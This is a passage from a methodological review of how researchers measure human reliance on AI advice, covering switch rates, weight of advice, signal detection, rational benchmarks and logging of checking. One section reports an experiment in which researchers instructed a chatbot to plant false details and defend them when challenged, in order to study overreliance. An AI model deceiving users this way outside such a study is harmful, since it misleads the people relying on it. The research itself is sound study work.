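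Raees and Papangelis sort the definitions into three "views". Ten studies use the traditional view, which compares only the final answer with the advice. Another ten use the appropriateness view, which is measured with RAIR and RSR. The remaining two use the dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Its labels can confuse readers who know the other definitions. For example, according to the review, correcting a wrong answer by following right advice is labeled "beneficial over-reliance".

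Researchers should check the formulas in the review's appendix before using them. The formula for RSR has the same numerator and denominator, so it would always equal 100%, and the formula for weight of advice has its numerator and denominator swapped.

### Estimating reliance without a first answer

If participants answer only once, researchers can't count switches, but they can estimate them with a no-AI group. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, did this when they reanalysed ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer and false headlines. For each question, they took the share of the no-AI group that disagreed with the AI as the potential for change. The actual change was the difference between the answers of the two groups, and dividing it by the potential gives an acceptance rate:

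(agreement with AI − agreement without AI) ÷ (1 − agreement without AI).

In the 100-trial example, plain answers give (0.89 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 72.5%, the same as the switch fraction. The same calculation gives 80% for the trials with right advice, which is RAIR, and 60% for those with wrong advice, which is 100% minus RSR.

The match is exact only because the example meets the method's assumptions. The first is that the no-AI group answered as the other participants would have without AI. Random assignment makes this plausible only if both groups work under similar conditions. The formula gives an acceptance rate of 54% without hedges and 39% with first-person hedges when applied to the average agreement rates in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment. But the no-AI group there searched far more than the AI groups, so both figures are rough at best.

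The second assumption is that nobody who would have given the AI's answer on their own switches to a different one after seeing it. Hedges could easily violate this, because "I'm not sure" may make people doubt an answer they were inclined to give. If three of the 60 people who initially agreed with the hedged answers had changed their minds, agreement would have been 75% and the estimated acceptance rate 37.5%, even though 45% of those who disagreed had switched.

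Estimates for single questions are also noisy. In the hotel-review dataset, only about five people judged each review in each condition. If three of the five people without the AI choose the same answer as the AI, and four of the five people with it do, the acceptance rate is 50%. If one more person with the AI chose that answer, the rate would be 100%, and if one fewer did, it would be zero.

Berger and colleagues set the reliance rate to zero when everyone in the no-AI group already agreed with the AI, and when the ratio was negative or above one. The first rule pulls the average down because it counts questions where nobody could have switched to the AI's answer as zero reliance. Replacing negative values with zero pulls the average up because it removes chance differences in one direction but keeps those in the other. Leaving out questions with no potential for change, keeping the negative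 values and pooling questions before dividing would avoid most of this bias.

Across the datasets, people adopted correct advice that contradicted their own answer in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. These averages combine estimates from no-AI groups with results from studies that recorded people's first answers.

Berger and colleagues also convert acceptance rates into two numbers from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. If *H* is the rate of accepting right advice and *F* the rate of accepting wrong advice, then

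*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a higher *c* means that they are more reluctant to accept advice of either kind.

In the 100-trial example, the hedge raises *d′* from 0.59 to 1.09 and *c* from −0.55 to 0.29, meaning that participants became better at telling good advice from bad but also more reluctant to follow the AI. Because the AI was right in 25 of the 40 disagreements, this reluctance offset most of the benefit of better discernment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise separates how often people follow the AI from how well they distinguish good advice from bad, and compares both with a rational benchmark.

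### Weight of advice for numerical answers

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 650 has a weight of 50/200 = 0.25. A weight of zero means they ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it fully.

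This measure picks up small influences that a yes/no answer would hide, but it is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and can become extreme when the two are close. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers dropped values above 5 or below −5.

A mean weight of advice of 0.5 could come from people who all moved halfway toward the advice, or from a group in which half copied it and half ignored it. The weights in Bo and colleagues' experiment mostly clustered near zero and one, so the average described few participants. Like the switch fraction, weight of advice doesn't show whether moving toward the advice was a good idea.

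### A full application

Bo and colleagues used nearly all of these methods in one experiment. They asked each of 400 crowdworkers on Prolific to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and answered again.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The control group saw a direct recommendation with a short explanation. The second group saw the same text with a reminder to verify it. For the third, the interface used red or pink to highlight words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out. The highlighting marks uncertainty as a verbal hedge would, and the reminder resembles the standing warnings in chatbots,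 though none of the groups saw a verbal hedge.

The results for the LSAT questions were:

| Group | RLR (RAIR) | RSR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| No final answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

The last column is the ratio RLR ÷ (1 − RSR), which Bo and colleagues call the appropriate reliance ratio. It divides how often people followed good advice by how often they followed bad advice, so a ratio of one means that they followed both equally often. Highlighting and withholding the answer significantly raised RSR and also lowered RLR, but the drop in RLR was not significant. Only the reminder significantly raised the ratio.

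That result is weak evidence for reminders. Its *p*-value was .04, and Bo and colleagues ran 36 tests, comparing three interventions with the control group on three measures, once for the LSAT and three times for the jars. One or two of those tests should come out significant by chance even if no intervention works, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for this. Accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between the groups.

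The ratio is also a flawed summary. If people accept 10% of good advice and 2% of bad advice, the ratio is five, which looks excellent even though they rejected 90% of the good advice. In the 100-trial example, the ratio rises from 1.33 to 3.0 while accuracy rises by one percentage point.

The LSAT results are hard to compare with other studies, partly because participants' initial answers were right only 36% of the time. Under Bo and colleagues' definition, many of the trials used to calculate RSR therefore probably began with a wrong answer. If wrong initial answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options, they would make up about 57% of the initial answers that disagreed with wrong advice.

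The published counts are also puzzling. If the researchers gave right and wrong advice equally often and at random, as they say, first answers should have matched right advice on about 18% of trials (0.36 × 0.5). Yet they report excluding only 12.9% of trials because the first answer matched the advice.

For the jars, Bo and colleagues had to decide how far someone must move for it to count as reliance. They tried three thresholds, with these results for the control group:

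| Weight of advice that counts as reliance | RLR | RSR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.07 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| Above 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.45 |

The same people look extremely gullible in the first row and fairly independent in the last. The choice of threshold also changed the conclusions about the interventions. Highlighting had no significant effect on RLR at the two lower thresholds but significantly lowered it at the highest. This suggests that highlighting stopped people from adopting the advice in full, but not from using it. Reporting several thresholds, as Bo and colleagues did, is much better than choosing one, especially if researchers name the main one in advance.

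They also had to define good advice for numerical estimates. They generated five levels of advice for each jar, from very low to very high, and judged each against the participant's first estimate, because advice that was far too low could still help someone whose guess was even lower. They counted estimates within 10% of the advice, with a further margin of 50, as agreement and left them out of the reliance analysis.

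Whether accuracy on the jars improved also depended on the measure. Participants' estimates were on average 20.2% too low before they saw the advice and 5.6% too low afterwards. But the average size of their errors, ignoring direction, rose from 45.7% to 47.0%. The advice made overestimates and underestimates cancel out more without bringing estimates closer to the right number on average.

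## Deciding whether the reliance was appropriate

Overreliance and underreliance rates, RAIR and RSR all depend on whether the AI's answer turned out to be right. Participants don't know this when they decide, so a sensible decision can be scored as a mistake.

Suppose an AI marks 100 yes/no answers as 80% certain and is well calibrated, so 80 of them are right. A participant who knows nothing about the subject does best by following all 100. Researchers who score reliance by outcome would record an overreliance rate of 100%, because the participant accepted all 20 wrong answers. The participant could lower that rate by rejecting 20 answers at random. On average, 16 of those would be right and four wrong, so the overreliance rate would fall to 80%, but the participant would end up with 68 right answers instead of 80.

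*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists several criteria that researchers use to call reliance excessive. One, which has the same flaw, treats reliance as excessive when people accept the AI's answers more often than those answers are right. The participant who accepts all 100 answers meets this criterion, although no other policy would score better. Another criterion, accepting wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, is much stronger evidence of excessive reliance, because people who choose at random accept both at the same rate on average.

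Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this scoring method "outcome-graded reliance" and recommend "strategy-graded reliance" instead. Under strategy grading, people rely appropriately if they accept the AI's answer when they should expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. In their example, an AI predicts that the borrowers on two loan applications with identical details will repay, but one repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, only the first prediction was appropriate to accept, though nobody could have told the two cases apart.

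What people should expect depends on what they know. Fok and Weld point out that a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Researchers therefore have to say which information participants should have used, and that includes the participant's own answer. If an AI is right with probability *a* and a participant is independently right with probability *h*, then when they disagree on a yes/no question, the AI is right with probability

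*a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*h*].

For an AI that is 80% certain, this gives 80% if the participant is guessing, 63% if they are right 70% of the time, and 31% if they are right 90% of the time. So an expert who rejects an "80% sure" answer may be right to do so, while a novice who does the same is probably making a mistake.

Outcome scoring is still useful for comparing groups. If randomly assigned groups see the same questions and the same AI answers, bad luck affects them equally, and a difference in RSR reflects a difference in behaviour. But an overreliance rate of 40% does not mean that people judged badly 40% of the time. Outcome scoring is fairer when participants can check the answer, because someone who skipped a ten-second search that would have exposed an error could have avoided it.

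### The rational benchmark

Guo, Wu and colleagues turned the idea of judging the strategy into a calculation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They imagine a decision-maker who has two recommendations for each question, the participant's own unaided answer and the AI's, and must choose between them. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two differ:

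*γ* = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ participant's own answer).

In the two-answer format, the switch fraction measures reliance. To find out whether it is too high or too low, Guo and colleagues compare the participants' average score, *B*, with three scores that a perfectly rational decision-maker would get. The score can be the share of right answers or any other payoff.

The rational baseline, *R*₀, is the better of two fixed rules, which are to always follow the AI and to always keep one's own answer. The rational benchmark, *R*, is the best average score attainable by choosing case by case, using everything the participant could see and knowing how likely each recommendation is to be right given that information. The mis-reliant benchmark, *R*ᵐ, is the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did but picks the most promising cases.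 From these, they calculate two losses:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀).

Reliance loss is the performance people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is what they lose by following it on the wrong questions. The denominator is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case instead of using a fixed rule. In this framework, people overrely if they follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker does, and underrely if they follow it less often. Researchers therefore can't detect overreliance in a single decision, because it is defined over a set of them.

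### One hundred disagreements

For example, suppose a participant's first answers differ from the AI's on 100 yes/no questions. The AI gives 60 of its answers without a hedge, and 42 of those (70%) are right. It hedges the other 40, and 16 of those (40%) are right. Because the questions are yes/no, the participant's first answer is right whenever the AI is wrong. Suppose also that the participant can use only the AI's wording to decide which answers to follow.

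| Policy | Unhedged answers followed | Hedged answers followed | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 60 | 0 | 66 |
| Best policy at 70% reliance | 60 | 10 | 64 |
| Always follow the AI | 60 | 40 | 58 |
| The participant | 48 | 22 | 56.8 |
| Never follow the AI | 0 | 0 | 42 |

The best policy is to follow every unhedged answer and reject every hedged one, which gives 42 + 24 = 66 right answers. The participant follows 80% of the unhedged answers and 55% of the hedged ones, and gets an average of 33.6 + 3.6 + 8.8 + 10.8 = 56.8 right. (The four numbers are for unhedged answers followed and rejected, then hedged answers followed and rejected.)

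The participant's reliance level is 70%, compared with 60% for the benchmark, so this is overreliance. The best way to follow 70 answers is to take all 60 unhedged ones and ten hedged ones, which scores 64, 2 points below the benchmark's 66. The participant lost 9.2 points in total, so 2 are due to the reliance level and the other 7.2 to poor discrimination. Always following the AI scores 58, so that is the rational baseline. Dividing each loss by the 8-point gap between the baseline and the benchmark gives a reliance loss of 0.25 and a discrimination loss of 0.90. These add up to more than one because the participant scored below the baseline.

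The participant overrelies, yet would have scored higher by following the AI every time. Suppose a warning makes the participant more sceptical of all the AI's answers, so that they follow 70% of unhedged answers and 45% of hedged ones. Their reliance level falls to 60%, exactly the appropriate level, but their score drops to 55.2 because most of the advice they newly reject is unhedged and usually right. Researchers should not treat a reliance level that matches the benchmark as evidence of good decisions.

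*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes this point more generally. According to its calculation, if an AI is right on two thirds of cases and people follow it on two thirds, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which of its answers they follow.

Outcome scoring also makes the ideal decision-maker look bad. In the example, someone who follows the benchmark policy accepts 18 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. Among the disagreements, that gives an overreliance rate of 43% and an underreliance rate of 28%, although nobody could do better using the wording alone.

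Measuring losses in points rather than reliance levels also avoids exaggerating small errors. If 49% of the hedged answers were right, the best policy would be to reject all 40, and if 51% were right, it would be to follow them all. The appropriate reliance level would jump from 60% to 100%, but the wrong policy would lose less than one right answer in either case.

Researchers who choose the questions can do most of this calculation before the main experiment, but they first need a pilot study in which people answer without AI. The pilot lets them work out how often the AI is right when people disagree with it, which is usually less often than it is right overall. Researchers should also check that the hedges help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, unlike the hedges in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, which were placed at random.

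### What happens with real data

In the example, every answer is either hedged or unhedged, so researchers can easily work out how often each kind is right. In most experiments, each question has its own text and appears only once or a few times. If researchers treat every question as a separate kind of case, their simulated decision-maker effectively knows which answers are right. In the example, this would raise the benchmark from 66 to 100, and the best score at 70% reliance from 64 to 88. The discrimination loss would then be 31.2 points instead of 7.2, and most of that loss would penalize the participant for not knowing things that nobody could have known from the wording, which is also the problem with outcome scoring.

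Guo and colleagues call this version an upper bound. They also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and using the average accuracy in each group, and they check on held-out data that the groups aren't too fine. They use the upper bound for their main results and report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. Studies of hedges should report both bounds, along with the benchmark for the wording alone.

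Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments, and in each case it changed or extended the original interpretation. Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the rational benchmark was barely above the baseline of always following the AI. The experiment could therefore show little about whether people can combine their judgement with an AI's, however well they performed. Participants did better when told the AI's accuracy than when shown a heatmap of important words. The two groups had similar reliance losses, so the advantage came from better discrimination.

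In a 2021 experiment with LSAT questions, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations didn't improve decisions, and they suspected that the explanations had made people overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI too often, but they calculate that this reduced performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from participants misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so telling them to trust the AI less would probably not have helped much.

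The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), compared two trial formats. Some participants saw an algorithm's prediction only after estimating whether a defendant would be arrested again, while others saw it immediately. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This suggests that answering first brings people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely. However, people who saw the prediction immediately never gave an unaided answer on the same case, so their reliance level can only be estimated.

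### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory also separates these two problems, using sensitivity (*d′*) and response bias (*c*). The participant in the example accepts 73% of the right advice and 66% of the wrong advice, which gives *d′* = 0.21 and *c* = −0.51. After the warning, *d′* is 0.19 and *c* is −0.24, so the participant is more reluctant to accept advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong. The benchmark policy has a *d′* of 0.78, which is the sensitivity the hedges make possible.

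Researchers need only two acceptance rates to calculate these numbers, so they don't have to simulate a rational decision-maker. The drawback is that the numbers don't show which response bias is best, since that depends on how accurate the AI and the person are. Berger and colleagues show that a neutral bias is best when the two are about equally accurate, and that people should be readier to accept advice when the AI is more accurate. (Researchers also have to adjust the data if someone accepts all or none of the advice, because *z* is then infinite.)

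Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice-taking with a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In the hotel-review data, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, advice-takers could have matched or beaten the procedure just by accepting more advice. In a set of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, advice-takers would have needed to become much better at telling good advice from bad.

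The averages suggest that reluctance to accept advice was the larger problem overall. Advice-takers accepted 34% of the AI's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. When the AI contradicted the first person, the second person sided with it on 71% of its right answers and 53% of its wrong ones. Sensitivity was nearly the same for the advice-takers (0.43) and the second person (0.48), but their response biases were very different (0.63 and −0.31). This calculation is rough because it uses averages across quite different tasks. Berger and colleagues blame both weak discrimination and too little reliance.

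Researchers should also say what they count as the "signal." *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses sensitivity and bias to describe how people weigh evidence about the case, not how they judge the AI's advice. Participants were about equally accurate with different AI designs, but they required less evidence before deciding when the AI recommended an answer. Expertise did not prevent this shift. A *d′* from this kind of study is not comparable with one based on accepting and rejecting advice.

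### A higher score without better judgement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues report a case where this separation changes the conclusion. Each of 240 participants saw listings for 16 used cars from a German website and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, gave advice based on the photographs and specifications. The researchers treated the judgement of three car experts as correct and selected listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

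One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, a third saw the overall verdict with an explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts with explanations. "Appropriate reliance" was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the fourth. But the researchers defined appropriate reliance as making the right final decision, so these figures only measure accuracy.

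| | Overall verdict only | All verdicts, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Followed the AI | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| Followed it when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.31 | −0.56 |

The last two rows come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published rates. Participants in the fourth group followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and their sensitivity hardly changed. Following a 75%-accurate AI on an extra 9.2% of trials, chosen at random, would raise accuracy by 9.2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 4.6 points. The actual increase was 5.1 points, so more frequent following explains nearly all of it. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time, the same change would have lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. Participants in all four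 groups would have done better by accepting every verdict.

Mishra and colleagues also found that participants followed the AI's advice more often when they were shown photograph and specification verdicts that agreed with each other. Showing these verdicts raised the rate of accepting right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Participants received no feedback, so they could not learn this, and in ordinary life agreement between two sources is often a good sign.

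The evidence that discrimination did not improve has limits. Only 16 listings in the pool had wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest change. Participants also answered just once, and no group worked without AI. As a result, the sensitivity figures mix knowledge of cars with the ability to judge the advice, and researchers can't calculate the rational benchmark from these data.

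### Objections to the benchmark

Researchers need to know how likely each answer is to be right to calculate the benchmark, but participants usually don't know this. Someone using an assistant for the first time cannot know that its hedged answers are right 40% of the time when the two of them disagree. If they believe the figure is 55%, it is rational to follow every answer, hedged or not. They then score 58 instead of 66 because of a false belief, not because they were careless or reasoned badly.

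This is a good objection to using the benchmark to judge people, but a weak one to using it to judge hedges, since a hedge is meant to tell people how likely an answer is to be right. To measure how much of the loss comes from missing information, researchers can tell a randomly chosen group how often hedged and unhedged answers are right when people disagree with them, and see how much of the loss disappears. Guo and colleagues recommend remedies such as displaying the AI's accuracy when people lack information, and better incentives or designs that make people think first when they have the information but don't use it.

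The benchmark also depends on a payoff. In the example, every right answer is worth the same, but accepting a wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than rejecting a right one, which changes when people should rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues' method works with any scoring rule, so researchers can calculate the benchmark for several plausible payoffs and report whether their conclusion holds under each. They should choose those payoffs before seeing the data.

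Effort is harder to deal with. The model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a person who can accept the AI's answer or work out their own, which takes effort. The person does best to accept whenever

*P*(AI right) > *P*(own answer right) − *λ*/(*ν* + *β*),

where *λ* is the cost of the effort and *ν* + *β* is the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose someone would be right 75% of the time and the AI 70%, and the effort costs a tenth of that difference. They should accept the AI's answer, because 0.70 is greater than 0.65. Guo and colleagues' calculation would treat this as a mistake, since it includes only the quality of the decision.

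Researchers can include effort in the payoff, but they must not choose its weight, *λ*, after seeing the results. If *λ* is high enough, accepting any advice becomes rational, and the benchmark can no longer identify overreliance. A better approach is to leave effort out of the main benchmark, report how long participants took, and show how large *λ* would have to be to justify their choices. Readers can then judge whether that value is plausible. An employer who wants accurate decisions may call the behaviour overreliance even if it makes sense for the employee.

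People may also want to make some decisions themselves, or keep practising a skill, even if an AI would do slightly better. The benchmark measures how much accuracy they give up by doing so, not whether they are wrong to want this. In the example, someone who never follows the AI gives up 24 right answers out of 100. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points to work by McLaughlin and Spiess that builds the decision-maker's preferences into the rational model, although researchers would still need a credible way to find out what those preferences are.

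For research on hedges, the most serious limitation of Guo and colleagues' framework is that the decision-maker has only two options. They acknowledge that this doesn't suit numerical answers, where people can settle somewhere in between. The framework also leaves out looking the answer up, which hedges are often meant to encourage. Suppose that in the example a search always finds the right answer, but searching reduces that answer's value from 1 to 0.65. Following an unhedged answer is worth 0.70 on average, and rejecting a hedged one is worth 0.60. The best policy is then to follow the unhedged answers and look up the hedged ones, which scores 68 instead of 66. Researchers can include this option in the benchmark only if they record what participants looked up and how long it took.

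## Recording checking, confidence and trust

A hedge can lead more people to check an AI's answer with little change in how often they agree with it. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but it seems like yes" and confirms the answer by looking it up will agree with the AI, as will someone who accepts it without a thought. Suppose 80 out of 100 people agree with a plain answer, ten of them after checking it, and 78 out of 100 agree with a hedged version, 40 of them after checking. Agreement barely changes, but the number of people who agree without checking falls from 70 to 38.

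In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, some people apparently kept giving the AI's answer but had found other reasons for it. Participants in the first-person group said they had based their answer on the AI's for 73.2% of unhedged questions and 57.4% of hedged ones, a drop of about 16 points, while agreement fell by only about six. In written comments, 11 participants in the hedged groups said they had visited the AI's links because it was uncertain, and 13 said they had searched for themselves for the same reason.

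People decide for themselves whether to check an answer, so comparing those who did with those who didn't can't establish that checking caused any difference in accuracy. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning both whether answers include hedges and whether people can search. If hedges improve accuracy only among people who can search, checking is probably the reason.

### Clicks and what people say they read

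Researchers can record checking by logging clicks on the AI's links or by asking participants what they did. Kim and colleagues did both in the medical experiment, and the two methods gave very different results. The ranges below cover the three groups that saw the AI's answers.

| | Clicked a link (logged) | Said they had read the linked sources |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the raw data | 30.6–34.9% of questions | 64.2–71.6% |
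| Estimate from the statistical model | 2.7–7.2% | 74.7–85.5% |

The researchers offer three explanations. The first is that the statistical models exaggerate the gap because they allow for differences between people and between questions, which were large. If most people never click and a few always do, a model's estimated click rate for a typical person will be close to zero even though the average rate is much higher.

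People can differ widely in how often they click on sources. A later paper, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), gave 308 Prolific participants eight difficult factual questions, four of them with clickable sources. On average, participants clicked a source on 25.8% of the questions with sources, but 189 people never clicked and 45 clicked on all four questions. Those 45 people account for more than half of the cases in which someone clicked. Researchers should therefore report the raw average and the number of people who never clicked, as well as any estimate from a statistical model.

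The second explanation is that people overstate how much they read. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people reported reviewing sources more often than asking a chatbot for a confidence score, but some admitted that clicking through felt like too much effort. The third is that people may count reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant in the medical experiment assumed that the AI was right if a link's title gave the same answer. This is a weak form of checking that a click log doesn't record.

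Logging hovers over references, which often open a short preview, captures some of the checking that click logs miss. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Both rates were below 25% for every chat assistant in the study, while satisfaction scores remained high.

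Clicking on a source does not mean that someone checked the answer properly. In the 2025 experiment, when the AI was wrong and had supplied sources, people who clicked on one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. The sources were real and mostly accurate, yet people who opened one still gave the AI's wrong answer on 63% of those questions. People who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not explain all of the 13-point difference.

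The setting also affects how often people click. In a smaller study that Kim and colleagues ran before the 2025 experiment, 16 people who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud had a click rate of 63.8%. They may have clicked more because someone was watching, but the live chatbot and the instructions not to search elsewhere could also explain it. By contrast, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found in browsing logs that people clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary.

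Outside searches are harder to record. A survey page can detect that someone has left it, but not where they went, so the medical experiment relied on participants' own reports. Researchers can build a search box into the study, which records every query but makes searching easier than usual. They can also ask participants to install a browser extension, but this reminds participants that someone is recording what they do.

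### Time, confidence and declining to answer

Time on a question is easy to record but hard to interpret. In the medical experiment, people who saw impersonal hedges spent 2.23 minutes on hedged questions and 1.84 minutes on unhedged ones. The hedges may have made them more careful, but confusion would also slow them down. Comparing times with the no-AI group is even less useful. The group with unhedged AI answers searched far less than the group without AI but took longer (2.13 minutes against 1.57), probably in part because they had an answer to read and more ratings to fill in. Online participants may also take breaks, so researchers should decide in advance how to treat very long times.

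Hedges strongly affect participants' ratings of their confidence in the AI's answer. On a five-point scale, first-person hedges lowered these ratings from 3.88 to 3.44, and impersonal hedges lowered them from 3.95 to 3.65. Both drops were significant. The ratings are a good way to find out whether participants noticed the hedges. But asking people to rate the AI's answer just before they give their own invites them to question it, which a real chatbot doesn't do. Leaving the rating out for a random part of the sample would show how much asking for it affects the results.

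Confidence in one's own answer is a different measure, and in the medical experiment it was a poor guide to accuracy. People who saw unhedged AI answers reported an average confidence of 4.30 out of five, compared with 4.22 for people without AI, who were more accurate. A five-point scale can't show whether either group was overconfident, because a "4" doesn't correspond to a particular share of right answers. To measure overconfidence, researchers should ask yes/no questions, have participants give a probability between 50% and 100% that each answer is right, and compare these probabilities with the share of answers that are right.

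The medical experiment also required a "yes" or "no" every time, so participants whom a hedge left undecided had to guess. Some experiments on pay and stakes also allow "I don't know", which separates doubt from disagreement. With this option, researchers need to report both how many questions people answered and how accurate those answers were, since accuracy can rise because people skip the hard questions.

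Experiments can also measure whether people want to ask more. In the 2025 experiment, participants either wrote a follow-up question for the AI or ticked a box saying they were satisfied. When the AI gave an explanation without sources, they wrote a question about equally often whether its answer was right (28.2%) or wrong (27.6%). When it gave sources without an explanation, they did so more often if the answer was wrong (47.1% against 34.4%). This suggests that the sources helped people notice that something was wrong. However, the AI never replied, and people may write a question out of curiosity as well as doubt.

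### Logging a whole task

All these measures are designed for participants who answer one question at a time. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses as 77 people from two universities worked with a live chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants had 15 minutes for each task. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give false information and to defend it if challenged.

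| Task | False information | How the researchers scored overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons | How much worse the ranking was with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarize a 700-word scientific article | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 that appeared in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the 20 that appeared in the plan |

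The researchers cut the logs into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group similar ones. They then looked for groups whose members had unusually high or low overreliance scores. Of 154 groups, they kept 54 that gave consistent results on held-out data, and 18 of these were linked to high or low overreliance.

In trip planning, high scorers pasted whole paragraphs five or six times a minute, while low scorers pasted less and edited what they had pasted. Low scorers began both trip planning and article summarization by reading the task. In the ranking task, high scorers went back to the chatbot for each item, while low scorers read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. When summarizing, high scorers scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while low scorers changed individual words. Some high scorers in the ranking task paused, questioned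 the chatbot and then accepted its answer, and one wrote that the chatbot had "convinced me".

Some of these links are partly built into the scoring. The chatbot's text contained the false details, so anyone who pasted it unedited carried them into the plan and got a high score. The reading and pausing patterns are more informative because they don't produce errors automatically. But only nine participants showed the pausing pattern. The chatbot was also instructed not to back down, so questioning it could never have exposed the error, whereas a real assistant might correct itself.

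Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. They also rescaled the ranking score so that the lowest-scoring participant gets zero and the highest gets one, which can make someone whose performance did not change look mildly overreliant. For example, if the changes in performance ranged from 20 points better to 60 points worse, someone who did equally well with and without the chatbot would score 0.25.

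None of this tested hedges, but researchers could use the same method to do so. They could randomly assign people to a hedged or unhedged version of the chatbot and see whether people edit more, or read the task first, when it hedges.

### Measuring reliance on long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a participant may use some and drop others, so researchers can measure reliance per claim rather than as agreement with a single answer. They list the claims the participant saw, mark each as right or wrong, and note which ones appear in the participant's own text. For example, if an answer makes 15 right claims and five wrong ones, and the participant uses eight of the right ones and two of the wrong ones, the participant has used 53% of the right claims and 40% of the wrong ones.

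Researchers need to count both the right and the wrong claims that participants use. Liu and colleagues counted only wrong claims, so someone who wrote a very short plan would appear to rely little on the chatbot. They also divided by all 20 false details in the trip-planning task, although participants would see a detail only if they asked about its topic. Dividing by the errors each person saw, which researchers can find in the chat log, would be fairer. Leaving out a right claim is weaker evidence of underreliance than including a wrong one is of overreliance, because writers leave things out for many reasons.

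Researchers can also ask participants which passages they doubt. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 people highlight anything uncertain in long AI-written texts and explain why. If the errors in the texts were known, researchers could use the highlights to calculate hit and false-alarm rates, and from those *d′*. But the *U-Lens* participants found it hard to decide how much to highlight. Some doubted a date, others a sentence or a whole paragraph, and others the connection between two statements. Researchers should therefore fix the units beforehand, for example by asking participants to accept or doubt each sentence.

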